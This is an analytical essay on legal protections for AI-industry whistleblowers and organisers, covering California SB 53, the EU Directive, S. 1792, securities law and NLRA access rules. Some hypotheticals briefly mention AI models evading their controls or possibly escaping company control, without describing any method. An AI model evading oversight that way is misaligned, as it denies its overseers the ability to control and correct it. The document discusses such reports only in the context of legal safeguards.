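Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of a state or federal law, or of a local, state or federal regulation, but she doesn't have to be right. She can report to a government agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. In a 2023 case about a nightclub called Kolla's, the California Supreme Court held that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knows about the problem. So an engineer wouldn't lose her protection just because the head of testing already knew about the problem she reported.

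SB 53 greatly expanded what section 1102.5 covers, because any employee can now report a breach of SB 53 as a violation of state law. If the company promised the test in the framework it published under SB 53, the engineer can rely on section 1102.5 whatever her job is.

The law forbids the company to punish her for reporting, or because it thinks she is about to report. It also forbids policies that stop staff from making such reports. If she sues, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The three-week gap would help her, but the company could cite any poor performance review from before the report.

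Even with that rule, employees can struggle to show why a company acted against them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague and that her objections played no part. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and other staff may decide from the timing alone that objecting is risky.

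### Reporting a danger under SB 53

Section 1102.5 doesn't protect an employee who reports a danger that involves no violation of law. SB 53 does, but only if the person is a covered employee and has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53's protections bind every frontier developer, including those too small to be required to have an anonymous internal process.

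California law defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly for whistleblowers than for the incidents companies must report to the state. The whistleblower definition includes a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that damages only property, while companies must report such a theft only if it causes death or bodily injury. The broader definition makes it easier for security staff to argue that they are covered employees, since preventing such thefts is their job.

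SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the definition implies a risk of 49 deaths is not bad enough to report, and that it excludes cyberattacks a human directs the model to carry out. An employee who worries that criminals will use a model to attack hospitals may therefore have no protection under the danger rule, regardless of how many patients might die.

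A covered employee may take her concern to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The Institute doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The danger rule doesn't protect her if she writes to the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' own incident reports. She could still report a violation of the law to the office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency.

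A covered employee needs only good faith to use the company's anonymous process, but she must have reasonable cause for her belief to be protected from retaliation. If she sincerely suspects a catastrophe on thin evidence and the company works out who she is, the anti-retaliation rule may not apply.

SB 53 uses the same burden of proof as section 1102.5 and can provide a faster remedy. A court must grant appropriate temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rule, and must also consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. For example, a judge could order the company to reinstate the engineer while the case continued. A trial might be years away, and the model she was worried about would be obsolete by then.

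Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that lawsuits under SB 53 will be long and expensive because the law's remedies are unclear and it doesn't provide for compensatory or punitive damages. This matters more to employees who report a danger that breaks no law, because they can rely only on SB 53. Employees who report a violation can also sue under section 1102.5.

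### Securities law

US securities law protects people who report that a company has misled its investors. A report about a missing safety test could qualify if, for example, the company told investors in a prospectus that it completes every promised test before its staff use a model.

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers employees of listed companies and of other companies that must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the US Supreme Court extended it to employees of a listed company's private contractors. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct she reports amounts to securities fraud, certain other frauds or a breach of SEC rules. The law protects reports to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. The burden of proof is close to California's. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024),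 the Supreme Court held that an employee does not have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous, letting someone who wins recover twice the lost pay. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018) that the law's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An engineer who is fired after telling only her manager about the false prospectus can use Sarbanes-Oxley, if it covers her company, but not Dodd-Frank.

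### The EU Directive and Article 87

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects far more people than American law does. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers and trainees, as well as staff of contractors and suppliers. It also covers former workers, and job applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. It extends protection to colleagues and relatives who might suffer at work because of the whistleblower's report, and to organisations connected with the whistleblower. An AI company therefore can't lawfully cancel an outside evaluator's contract because one of the evaluator's staff reported a breach.

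Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports that someone has infringed the Act. The person reporting must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true at the time of the report and concerned a breach of law the Directive covers. Their motives are irrelevant. The Directive defines a breach to include both unlawful conduct and conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules. An employee could therefore argue that a company committed a breach if it ran every evaluation the Act required but designed them to find nothing.

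Under EU law, a whistleblower may use the company's channel or go straight to a public authority. The authority must acknowledge the report within seven days, unless the whistleblower asks it not to or it reasonably believes that doing so would expose their identity. It must give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The law also protects people who report to EU bodies, and the European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for anonymous reports about the AI Act in November 2025. People who go public are protected only in limited circumstances.

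The Directive bans threats and attempts at retaliation as well as retaliation itself, and its examples include blacklisting and ending a contract for goods or services early. Retaliation is easier to prove than in California because the engineer need not show that her report contributed to her dismissal. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the court must presume that the employer retaliated, and the employer has to justify its action.

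These protections would help the engineer in Dublin but probably not her colleague in San Francisco. The colleague could report to the AI Office, but an American court would be unlikely to apply the Directive if she were fired for it.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a 2025 Senate bill, would create one. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at any business that pays them for work, not only at frontier developers.

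The U.S. Senate bill would protect reports about two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. An "AI violation" is either a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Such a failure can count even if it breaks no law, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. The person making the report must reasonably believe that what they are reporting fits one of these definitions.

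The bill would protect reports made to regulators, law enforcement agencies, members of Congress, and supervisors and colleagues with authority to act. An employer could not dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise discriminate against someone for reporting, even after the job had ended. Someone who won a retaliation case could get the job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, compensation including legal costs, and any other appropriate remedy. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not insist on private arbitration first.

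The whistleblower would have to complain to the Department of Labor before suing. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) mentions a six-year limit, but that applies to lawsuits. For complaints to the department, the bill adopts the procedure for airline whistleblowers, which allows only 90 days. Someone who waited four months after her dismissal might therefore lose the chance to sue, though the drafters could fix this by adding one sentence.

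They should probably also fix the treatment of state law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, think the bill already does most of what a strong law should, but warn that it could leave out employees who report violations of state AI laws, and evaluators under contract to test frontier models. The state-law gap matters for the engineer because a company that skips a test promised in its SB 53 framework breaks California law, not federal law. To be protected under the bill, she would have to argue that the company had failed to respond to a specific danger, but without the test, nobody knows whether there is one. The existing California law therefore protects her report better than the bill would.

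Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to the labour committee. In a statement from the Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2025), Grassley argued that too many people working in AI feel unable to speak up when they see something wrong. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups later urged the labour committee's chairman to support the bill. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,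 Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### New York, Illinois and newer federal bills

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers current and former employees and individual contractors. It protects them when they report a practice that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that harm to a single person can be enough. Unlike California, New York usually requires workers to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when a worker reasonably fears that her supervisor would destroy evidence.

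Illinois changed its Whistleblower Act in 2025 to cover good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Unlike New York's law, the Act generally doesn't protect genuinely independent contractors.

Congress may change what these states can do. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), which included a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. They later split the draft into separate bills. According to Trahan's office, one of these, the FRONTIER Act, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined package could reach a floor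 vote in December.

If Congress replaced SB 53's duties with federal ones, section 1102.5 could still protect Californians who reported a breach, because it covers violations of federal law. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so covered employees could lose its separate protection for reporting dangers unless Congress preserved that protection or passed something similar.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they must believe | To whom they may report | What the employer may not do | Who must prove what |
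|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | The company broke SB 53, or poses a catastrophic danger | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues who can act | Retaliate, or ban reports by policy or contract | Employee: the report contributed. Employer: clear and convincing evidence of another reason |
| California section 1102.5 | Employees | Someone broke a law or regulation | Government agencies, superiors, colleagues who can act | Retaliate, or ban reports by policy | As under SB 53 |
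| US securities law | Employees of companies that report to the SEC, and of their contractors | The company committed fraud or broke SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, superiors; Dodd-Frank requires a report to the SEC | Retaliate | As under SB 53, for Sarbanes-Oxley |
| EU Directive with Article 87 | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, former workers and others | Someone breached the AI Act or other EU law the Directive covers | The company's channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Retaliate, threaten to or try to | Worker: a report and a harm. Employer: a justification |
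| New York section 740 | Employees and individual contractors, current and former | The employer broke a law, or poses a substantial and specific danger | Superiors; public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Retaliate | Worker: the link. Employer may prove other grounds |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | As in New York | Superiors and government agencies | Retaliate | Employee: the link. Employer may prove that it acted only on other grounds |
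| S. 1792 (proposed) | Employees and contractors, current and former | The company broke federal law, ignored a substantial and specific danger, or left AI open to theft | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, colleagues who can act | Retaliate, even after the job ends, or rely on a waiver | As under SB 53, for complaints to the Department of Labor |

### Who and what the laws leave out

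If the company did run the promised test but made it so easy that any model would pass, the engineer might think her colleagues are using a dangerous model even though nobody has broken a rule. California would protect her only if she is a covered employee and can reasonably claim that the danger is catastrophic. New York and Illinois would require her to show only a substantial and specific danger. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 is broader still. It covers a worker who reasonably believes that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that reporting it is in the public interest.

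Even those laws don't fit AI well. An engineer at a chemical plant can point to a specific danger, such as a cracked valve. An AI engineer reporting a weak test may be unable to, because the test doesn't show what the model might do. The engineer may have to argue from how similar models behaved, and a judge might reasonably find that too vague.

California employees outside the covered group can still be protected if they report a false statement by the company instead of the danger itself. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the company has publicly claimed that its model can't evade its controls, and a product engineer has seen it do so, Section 1102.5 protects him for reporting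 the false statement. He doesn't have this option if the company has said nothing on the subject.

SB 53 leaves out contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The final amendment also removed board members and corporate officers. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests a good lawyer could argue that some contractors are covered anyway. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the argument might work for people who work full-time for one company on long contracts, but few contractors would want to risk their income on it.

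People who work for outside evaluators are usually employees of the evaluating organisation, so section 1102.5 bars that organisation from punishing them. It doesn't clearly stop the AI company from ending the organisation's access. S. 1792 may have the same weakness, because it defines an employer as someone who pays the individual for work, and any payment from the AI company goes to the organisation.

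Every American law in the table also limits who may receive the report. In general, the recipient must be an official, a superior or a colleague with power to act. Journalists don't qualify, nor do independent researchers who could tell the engineer whether her worry is sensible. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it dismissed in October of sharing information with "a third-party AI safety organization". Whistleblower law would probably not protect that disclosure even if everything they shared was true and alarming.

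### How much to protect

Sayidali and colleagues argue for broad protection because employees see AI's risks first, often before a law forbids them. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. Media coverage made OpenAI back down, but the law would have offered him little help. The 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed the 2024 open letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't protect them, since the risks they feared were mostly not yet illegal. On this view, a law that protects only reports of illegality will protect AI staff only after legislators have understood the danger, when warnings from staff will be less useful.

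People who favour limits on these protections usually point to cost, secrecy and error. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A critic quoted by San Francisco Public Press said companies wanted to reduce the risk of bad publicity and of exposing their trade secrets. Secrecy can also protect the public, since a report explaining how a model evades its safeguards could help someone else defeat them. That is one reason the Legislature exempted whistleblowers' reports from the state's public records law. Even the Institute for Law & AI, which mostly criticises the law for covering too narrow a group, accepts that people responsible for handling safety incidents can best assess the risks and will probably make better-informed reports.

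The strongest argument for excluding contractors is the risk of error. A contractor who sees one spreadsheet is more likely to misunderstand it than the person who runs the testing programme, and an agency that receives too many mistaken reports could miss an important one. But the laws already require a reasonable belief, and a judge can consider how little the contractor knew. Excluding contractors altogether also deters those who are right from reporting.

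The need for secrecy is a better reason to limit who may receive a disclosure than to limit who may make one. A trade secret is as safe with the Attorney General when a contractor reports it as when an employee does. Extending protection to contractors would also cost a company little, since a ban on retaliation requires no new hotline or staff. A company that doesn't retaliate would mainly risk having to defend some weak lawsuits. Cost is a better reason to limit the duty to run an internal channel, and California could have kept that duty narrow while protecting everyone who reports.

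### Three cases

A safety researcher in San Francisco assesses whether her company's models could escape its control. The company has run every test it promised, but she still believes the newest model could cause a catastrophe. She tells her manager, then the Attorney General. She is almost certainly a covered employee, so SB 53 protects both reports if her belief is reasonable, even though the company has broken no law. If the company dismisses her, she can immediately ask a judge for temporary relief. If she also emails her analysis to a friend at a safety nonprofit, the company can say it dismissed her for that. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, which her email might provide.

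A data-labelling contractor in Sacramento works for a small firm that checks answers for an AI company. His instructions are to approve answers that explain how to make a nerve agent. If he is the labelling firm's employee and has reasonable cause to believe that someone is breaking the law, section 1102.5 protects him from retaliation by the firm when he tells the Attorney General. He probably has no such protection if he writes to the AI company's safety team, because its staff are neither his superiors nor his colleagues. The AI company could also ask the firm to take him off the project. If he believes only that the instructions are dangerous, he has no clear protection in California. S. 1792 would protect him from the labelling firm if he told a regulator about a specific danger, but probably not from the AI company, which doesn't pay him. If he worked in Dublin, the Directive would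 cover him as a supplier's worker if the instructions breached the AI Act.

A former employee left her AI company in March, still holding shares. In October she reads its latest safety report, recognises a false statement about a test she worked on, and reports it to the Attorney General. The company then excludes her from its next share sale. Section 1102.5 would stop a new employer from punishing her for reports she made in her old job. It is much less clear that it stops her old company from punishing her for a report she made after leaving. SB 53 defines a covered employee in the present tense, which doesn't help her. The Directive would cover her if she had worked in Dublin and the false statement breached the AI Act. S. 1792 also covers former employees, but a false statement under SB 53 breaks only state law, so she would have to show a violation of federal law or a specific danger.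 Reinstatement and double back pay would be of little use to her because she resigned, so she would have to ask for her place in the share sale under the bill's provision for "any other appropriate remedy".

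## When labour law lets outside organisers reach employees

Whistleblower laws protect people who take certain kinds of information to certain recipients, whereas American labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even if nobody has broken a law. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to organise and to act together ("concerted activity") for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not their workplace has a union. An employer that interferes with these rights commits an unfair labour practice. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that applies the Act, can order the employer to reinstate an employee and pay lost wages, but it can't impose fines. Employees have only six months to file a charge.

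Outsiders have much weaker rights than employees, and those rights depend on the rights of the employees they want to reach. A union can make an American employer admit its organisers only in rare cases, and the staff of AI companies fall well outside them. Britain introduced a far more generous rule in October 2026.

### What employees may do at work

In *Republic Aviation v. NLRB* (1945), an aircraft manufacturer that banned all soliciting in its factory had dismissed an employee for handing out union membership cards during his lunch break. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Board's view that an employer can ban union activity during working time but needs special circumstances to ban it during breaks. *Lechmere, Inc. v. NLRB* (1992), the Court's main case on outside organisers, restates the test, under which an employer may restrict employees' discussions of organising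 only if it can show that the restriction is necessary to maintain production or discipline.

The engineer who found the missing test could therefore ask colleagues in the company canteen at lunch to sign a joint letter about how managers treat people who raise problems, but she would not automatically have a right to show them confidential test records.

*Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) extended section 7 beyond disputes with one's own employer. Employees of a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter on their own time. Parts of it opposed writing an anti-union law into the state constitution and criticised a presidential veto of a minimum wage increase. The company argued that these subjects had nothing to do with its relations with its staff. The Supreme Court disagreed because employees often try to improve their working lives by appealing to legislators or supporting workers elsewhere.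 It added that some causes are too weakly connected to employees' interests to be protected, but did not say how close the connection must be.

Many senior staff have no section 7 rights. Congress excluded supervisors and independent contractors in 1947. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, reward or direct other workers, or to effectively recommend such actions. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managers, meaning people who shape company policy or have discretion in carrying it out. Job titles don't determine who is excluded. An engineer who runs tests that someone else has chosen is probably covered, while a head of evaluations who decides which tests to run probably isn't. The person who knows most about why a company skipped a test may therefore have no section 7 protection if they join a protest about it.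 They might still be able to report it under SB 53, which excludes corporate officers but not managers in general.

### When a protest about AI safety counts

Section 7 covers a protest only if it is concerted and aims at employees' mutual aid or protection. In two decisions about Meyers Industries in the 1980s, the Board held that employees act in concert when they act with colleagues or on their authority. An employee acting alone can also qualify by trying to start group action or by bringing a group's complaint to management.

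After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several researchers at AI companies posted warnings. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, The Irish Times reported. A researcher who posts only a personal estimate of the danger is probably acting alone. He would have a better claim to protection under labour law if he also asked colleagues to join him in demanding a change at work.

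In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories worked for nearly a dozen firms, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Section 7 protects employees who join forces with people at other companies, and *Eastex* protects appeals to government, so neither the mix of employers nor the appeal to government would disqualify the letter from protection.

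The letter's purpose might put it outside the protection of labour law. The signatories wrote about the danger of AI developing faster than people can understand or control it, and about society's need to buy time. They did not mention pay, hours, job security or their own safety. A lawyer for one of them could reasonably argue that the letter concerns the automation of AI research, and that many signatories do this research for a living. But a judge might reply that the letter treats automation as a threat to the public, not to the signatories' jobs.

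In 2004 the Board refused to protect employees in a similar position, two nurses at a New York nursing home who had phoned a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. The nurses worked in the same heat as the residents, but the Board held that their call was about the residents' welfare and not their own working conditions, so section 7 did not cover it. By contrast, in *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962) the Supreme Court protected seven machinists who walked out of a bitterly cold workshop, because they were protesting about their own working conditions.

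Employees who publicly criticise their company's product also risk being dismissed for disloyalty. During a dispute with their employer, technicians at a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but didn't mention the dispute. In 1953 the Supreme Court allowed the station to dismiss them. An AI company could make the same disloyalty argument against a researcher who tells the public that its model is dangerous without connecting this to how the company treats its staff.

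Suppose a dozen of the engineer's colleagues write to their chief executive about the missing test. If they write only that the model might harm the public and the company should stop using it, they may have no protection under section 7. They would have a stronger claim to protection if they wrote that they have to work every day with a model nobody has properly checked, that managers have pressed them to skip steps, and that they want a promise that the company won't punish anyone for objecting. Their jobs could depend on how they word the same worry, so a careful organiser would ask a labour lawyer to read the draft.

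Nobody has had to test the law over *Pacing the Frontier*, because the companies mostly welcomed it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that the signatories also included OpenAI's chief scientist and vice presidents at Meta and Google, and that OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements. People that senior are almost certainly supervisors or managers, so section 7 would not have protected them from dismissal. Their signatures probably made it safer for junior staff to sign. A petition that the chief executive opposed would be a much better test of how freely staff can speak.

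The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff may have a stronger claim to section 7 protection than the letter, because it aims to hold companies to their safety commitments. Demanding that an employer keep its promises to staff about how it will test and use models is closer to complaining about working conditions than appealing for an international effort is. If the coalition lobbied only about risks to the public, its members would face the same objection as the nurses.

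Pamela Mishkin had already left OpenAI when she announced the coalition. Current employees could discuss it in OpenAI's canteen, but the company could ask Mishkin to leave because she would be an outsider.

### Babcock, Lechmere and the inaccessibility exception

The Supreme Court first set out the rule for outside organisers in *NLRB v. Babcock & Wilcox* (1956). The company's factory stood on an isolated 100-acre site, and nearly all its employees drove to work and parked in a company car park at the end of a 100-yard driveway. The union obtained addresses for about 100 employees, a fifth of the workforce, and sent them three mailings. It reached others by phone or at home. The National Labor Relations Board thought these methods ineffective and ordered the company to let organisers hand out leaflets in the car park.

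The Supreme Court overruled the Board because the Board had treated outsiders like employees. Section 7 gives rights to employees, and nonemployee organisers benefit only indirectly, because employees need to be able to learn about unions from other people. An employer can therefore usually keep outside organisers off its property. The inaccessibility exception applies where the location of the workplace and the employees' homes puts employees beyond the reach of reasonable efforts to communicate with them.

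*Lechmere* showed how narrow that exception is. In June 1987 a union began trying to organise about 200 employees at a shop in a retail plaza in Newington, Connecticut. Its full-page advertisement in a local newspaper drew little response. Its organisers then put leaflets on cars in the corner of the car park where employees mostly parked. Lechmere, which owned the shop and part of the car park, told them to leave and removed the leaflets.

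The organisers moved to a grassy strip, almost all of it public land, between the car park and the main road. They tried to hand leaflets to drivers and picketed there every day for a month, then on and off for another six. They also wrote down number plates in the employees' parking area and traced the owners through the state's motor vehicle department, which gave them the names and addresses of 41 employees. After four mailings, some phone calls and some home visits, one person had signed a union card.

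The Board found that Lechmere had broken the law. It applied the balancing test from *Jean Country* (1988), which weighed the harm to employees' section 7 rights from excluding the organisers against the harm to the employer's property rights from admitting them. The Board gave special weight to whether the organisers had other reasonable ways to reach employees, but this was only one factor. It could therefore order access when organisers had some poor way of reaching employees and the employer would lose little by letting them into a car park already open to shoppers.

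The Supreme Court rejected that approach by six votes to three. A union must first show that it has no reasonable way to reach employees away from the employer's property. The Board balances the two sides' interests only if the union shows this. Otherwise the union loses, however little its access would harm the employer.

The union bears the burden of proof, which the Court called heavy. Showing that the other methods are awkward or work badly is not enough. Lechmere's employees didn't live on its property, so the Court presumed that the union could reach them, and the 41 addresses tended to confirm this. The Court thought signs on the grassy strip would have been enough to tell the other employees about the campaign. The single signed card did not help the union much, because the Court considered the main question to be whether the union could reach employees, not whether it persuaded them.

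Justice White, in a dissent that Justice Blackmun joined, argued that *Babcock* called for accommodating both sides with as little damage to either as possible, and that it allowed organisers access in more places than logging camps and the like. In his view, the Board could consider that Lechmere's car park was open to the public, unlike a secluded factory's, and that its employees lived all over a large metropolitan area. He also doubted that holding up a sign beside a road gives employees a real chance to learn what a union offers. Justice Stevens agreed with these points in a separate dissent.

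White's point about the sign is persuasive. A driver can learn from a placard that a union exists but can't ask questions. He also argued that courts should defer to the Board's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but that argument lost most of its force when the Supreme Court abandoned this kind of deference in 2024.

The Court's examples of inaccessible workplaces were logging camps, mining camps and mountain resort hotels, where employees live on or near the employer's property and are cut off from the normal flow of information. Most AI researchers live in large cities, and many list their employers on public websites. Two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort to gather signatures for the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. A company that wanted to keep organisers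 out could cite the letter as evidence that outsiders can reach its staff without entering its offices. That evidence would be imperfect, because the signers may have been the easiest employees to reach.

A union might still qualify for the exception if an AI company housed construction workers in a camp beside a remote data centre, or moved its researchers to a guarded compound where they also lived. Strict security at an ordinary office wouldn't be enough, because the staff go home at night. Secrecy about what happens inside doesn't count either. The exception exists so that employees can hear about organising, so admitting safety watchdogs who want to learn about models would require a different argument.

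### Employers who let other outsiders in

A union can also gain access by showing that the employer's rules discriminate against it. This is separate from the inaccessibility exception, so it applies even if the union could reach employees elsewhere. The union could not have shown this against Lechmere because the company had turned away everyone, including the Salvation Army and the Girl Scouts.

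The Board has since made discrimination harder to prove. A Kroger supermarket in Virginia had let charities use its property but removed union representatives asking customers to boycott the shop. In 2019 the Board sided with Kroger because collecting for charity and calling for a boycott are different activities. Under that decision, a union has to show that the employer admitted outsiders doing something similar.

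AI companies often invite outsiders to give talks, but a professor's recent lecture on AI risk probably wouldn't give a union the right to enter a company and recruit staff. The union would have a better case if the company had let another group set up a table in the canteen and sign up members.

### Contractors' staff and company email

Cleaners, security guards and software contractors may work in an AI company's offices every day without being its employees. The company owns or controls the property, as Lechmere did, but workers employed by another firm have section 7 rights of their own. The Board has struggled to decide whether to treat them like the company's own employees or like outside organisers.

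In 2011 the US National Labor Relations Board decided whether the New York-New York casino in Las Vegas could stop off-duty restaurant workers from handing out leaflets on its property. They worked for a separate company that ran restaurants inside the casino. The Board held that a property owner can exclude such workers only if it proves that they significantly interfere with its use of the property, or that it has another legitimate business reason, such as maintaining production or discipline. This puts contractors' staff in a much better position than outside union organisers.

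The Board replaced the casino test in 2019, in a case about symphony musicians who handed out leaflets outside a performing arts centre in Bexar County, Texas. The musicians regularly played there but worked for the orchestra. The new test let the centre exclude a contractor's staff unless they worked regularly and exclusively on its property and had no reasonable alternative way to communicate. An appeals court rejected the Board's reasoning in 2021, and the Board restored the casino test in 2022.

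If the 2022 decision still applies, a contractor who maintains an AI company's testing software could therefore use the company's canteen in her own time to discuss working conditions with other contractors. Staff of an embedded evaluator, who enter the premises by agreement with the company, might claim a similar right. But the rule protects organising over their own working conditions, and would not give them a right to question the company's employees about safety tests.

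The Board has also reversed itself twice on email. In 2007 it held that employees had no right to use an employer's email system for organising. In 2014 it gave that right to employees who already used the system for work, as long as they organised in their own time. It withdrew the right in 2019, in a case about Caesars Entertainment's Rio hotel and casino in Las Vegas. An employer can now reserve its email and other computer systems for business, but it can't single out section 7 activity for a ban, and it must allow that activity on its systems in the rare workplace where employees have no other reasonable way to communicate with one another.

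Some of the talk about organising after Coxon resigned took place in office messaging channels. Under the *Caesars* rule, employers could limit those channels to work, but a company that let staff discuss politics and films while deleting every message about a union would risk a complaint. Whatever the rule, employees would be wise to use their own phones, because an employer can usually read messages on its own system.

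### What a state can require

A state might try to give organisers the access that federal law denies them. California did this for farms in 1975, with a regulation that let union organisers onto a farm for up to three hours a day on as many as 120 days a year. Cedar Point Nursery, a strawberry grower, challenged the regulation after organisers with bullhorns entered one of its sheds early one morning in 2015.

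In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the regulation took the growers' property. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, even if it takes only the right to keep people out for a few hours. California could therefore no longer give organisers this access without compensating the growers. Under a similar law for AI offices, the government would almost certainly have to compensate the companies too.

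The Court's ruling still allows government inspections. A state can make access a condition of a licence or permit if the inspection is closely related to the risk the licence addresses. SB 53 has no licensing scheme, so California would have to create one before it could attach such a condition. A state can also keep using traditional powers of entry, such as police entry to execute a warrant. The Court distinguished California's regulation from the limited access that *Babcock* allows, because under *Babcock* a union has to show a need for access in each case. It did not decide whether that limited access might sometimes be a taking too.

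Outsiders can occasionally enter a workplace with a government safety inspector. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency for workplace safety, lets an employee representative accompany its inspectors. Under a 2024 rule, that representative can come from outside the company, such as a union official or an engineer, if the inspector finds good cause to consider the person reasonably necessary to a thorough inspection. Relevant technical knowledge or the ability to speak the employees' language can be reason enough. Business groups quickly sued to overturn the rule.

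This route would seldom help with AI safety, because inspectors look for hazards to workers, and a missing test on a model that might harm the public usually isn't one. They might take more interest if a model controlled laboratory robots or other machinery that could injure staff. Also, in California, the state's own agency carries out most workplace safety inspections.

Some of these rules are much easier to change than others. The table shows where each one comes from and who could change it. Anyone relying on a Board decision or on the inspection rule should first check that it is still in force.

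| Subject | Source of the rule | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees organising on their own time | Supreme Court, 1945 | Congress or the Supreme Court |
| Employees' appeals to legislators and the public | Supreme Court, 1978 | Congress or the Supreme Court |
| Outside organisers | Supreme Court, 1956 and 1992 | Congress or the Supreme Court |
| Discrimination between outside groups | Board, 2019 | A new Board majority, the courts or Congress |
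| Contractors' staff on site | Board, 2011, restored in 2022 | A new Board majority, the courts or Congress |
| Company email | Board, 2019 | A new Board majority, the courts or Congress |
| State laws giving organisers access | Supreme Court, 2021 | The Supreme Court, or a constitutional amendment |
| Outsiders at safety inspections | Federal regulation, 2024 | The Labor Department, the courts or Congress |

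Democrats have repeatedly introduced the PRO Act, a labour bill that would restore employees' right to organise over company email. Even if the next Congress passed it, President Trump could veto it.

### Britain's access agreements

In Great Britain, a union can now ask to enter a workplace even if it could easily reach the staff elsewhere. Section 59 of the *Employment Rights Act 2025* created this right by adding a chapter to the main trade union law of 1992, according to Knights' *Trade unions to gain unprecedented right of access under new rules* (2026). Before this, unions generally needed the employer's consent (Mondaq, *Employment Rights Act*). The government confirmed its October measures on 25 September (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act*, 2026), and the union changes took effect on 30 October,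 according to Lindsays' *Employment Rights Act* (2026).

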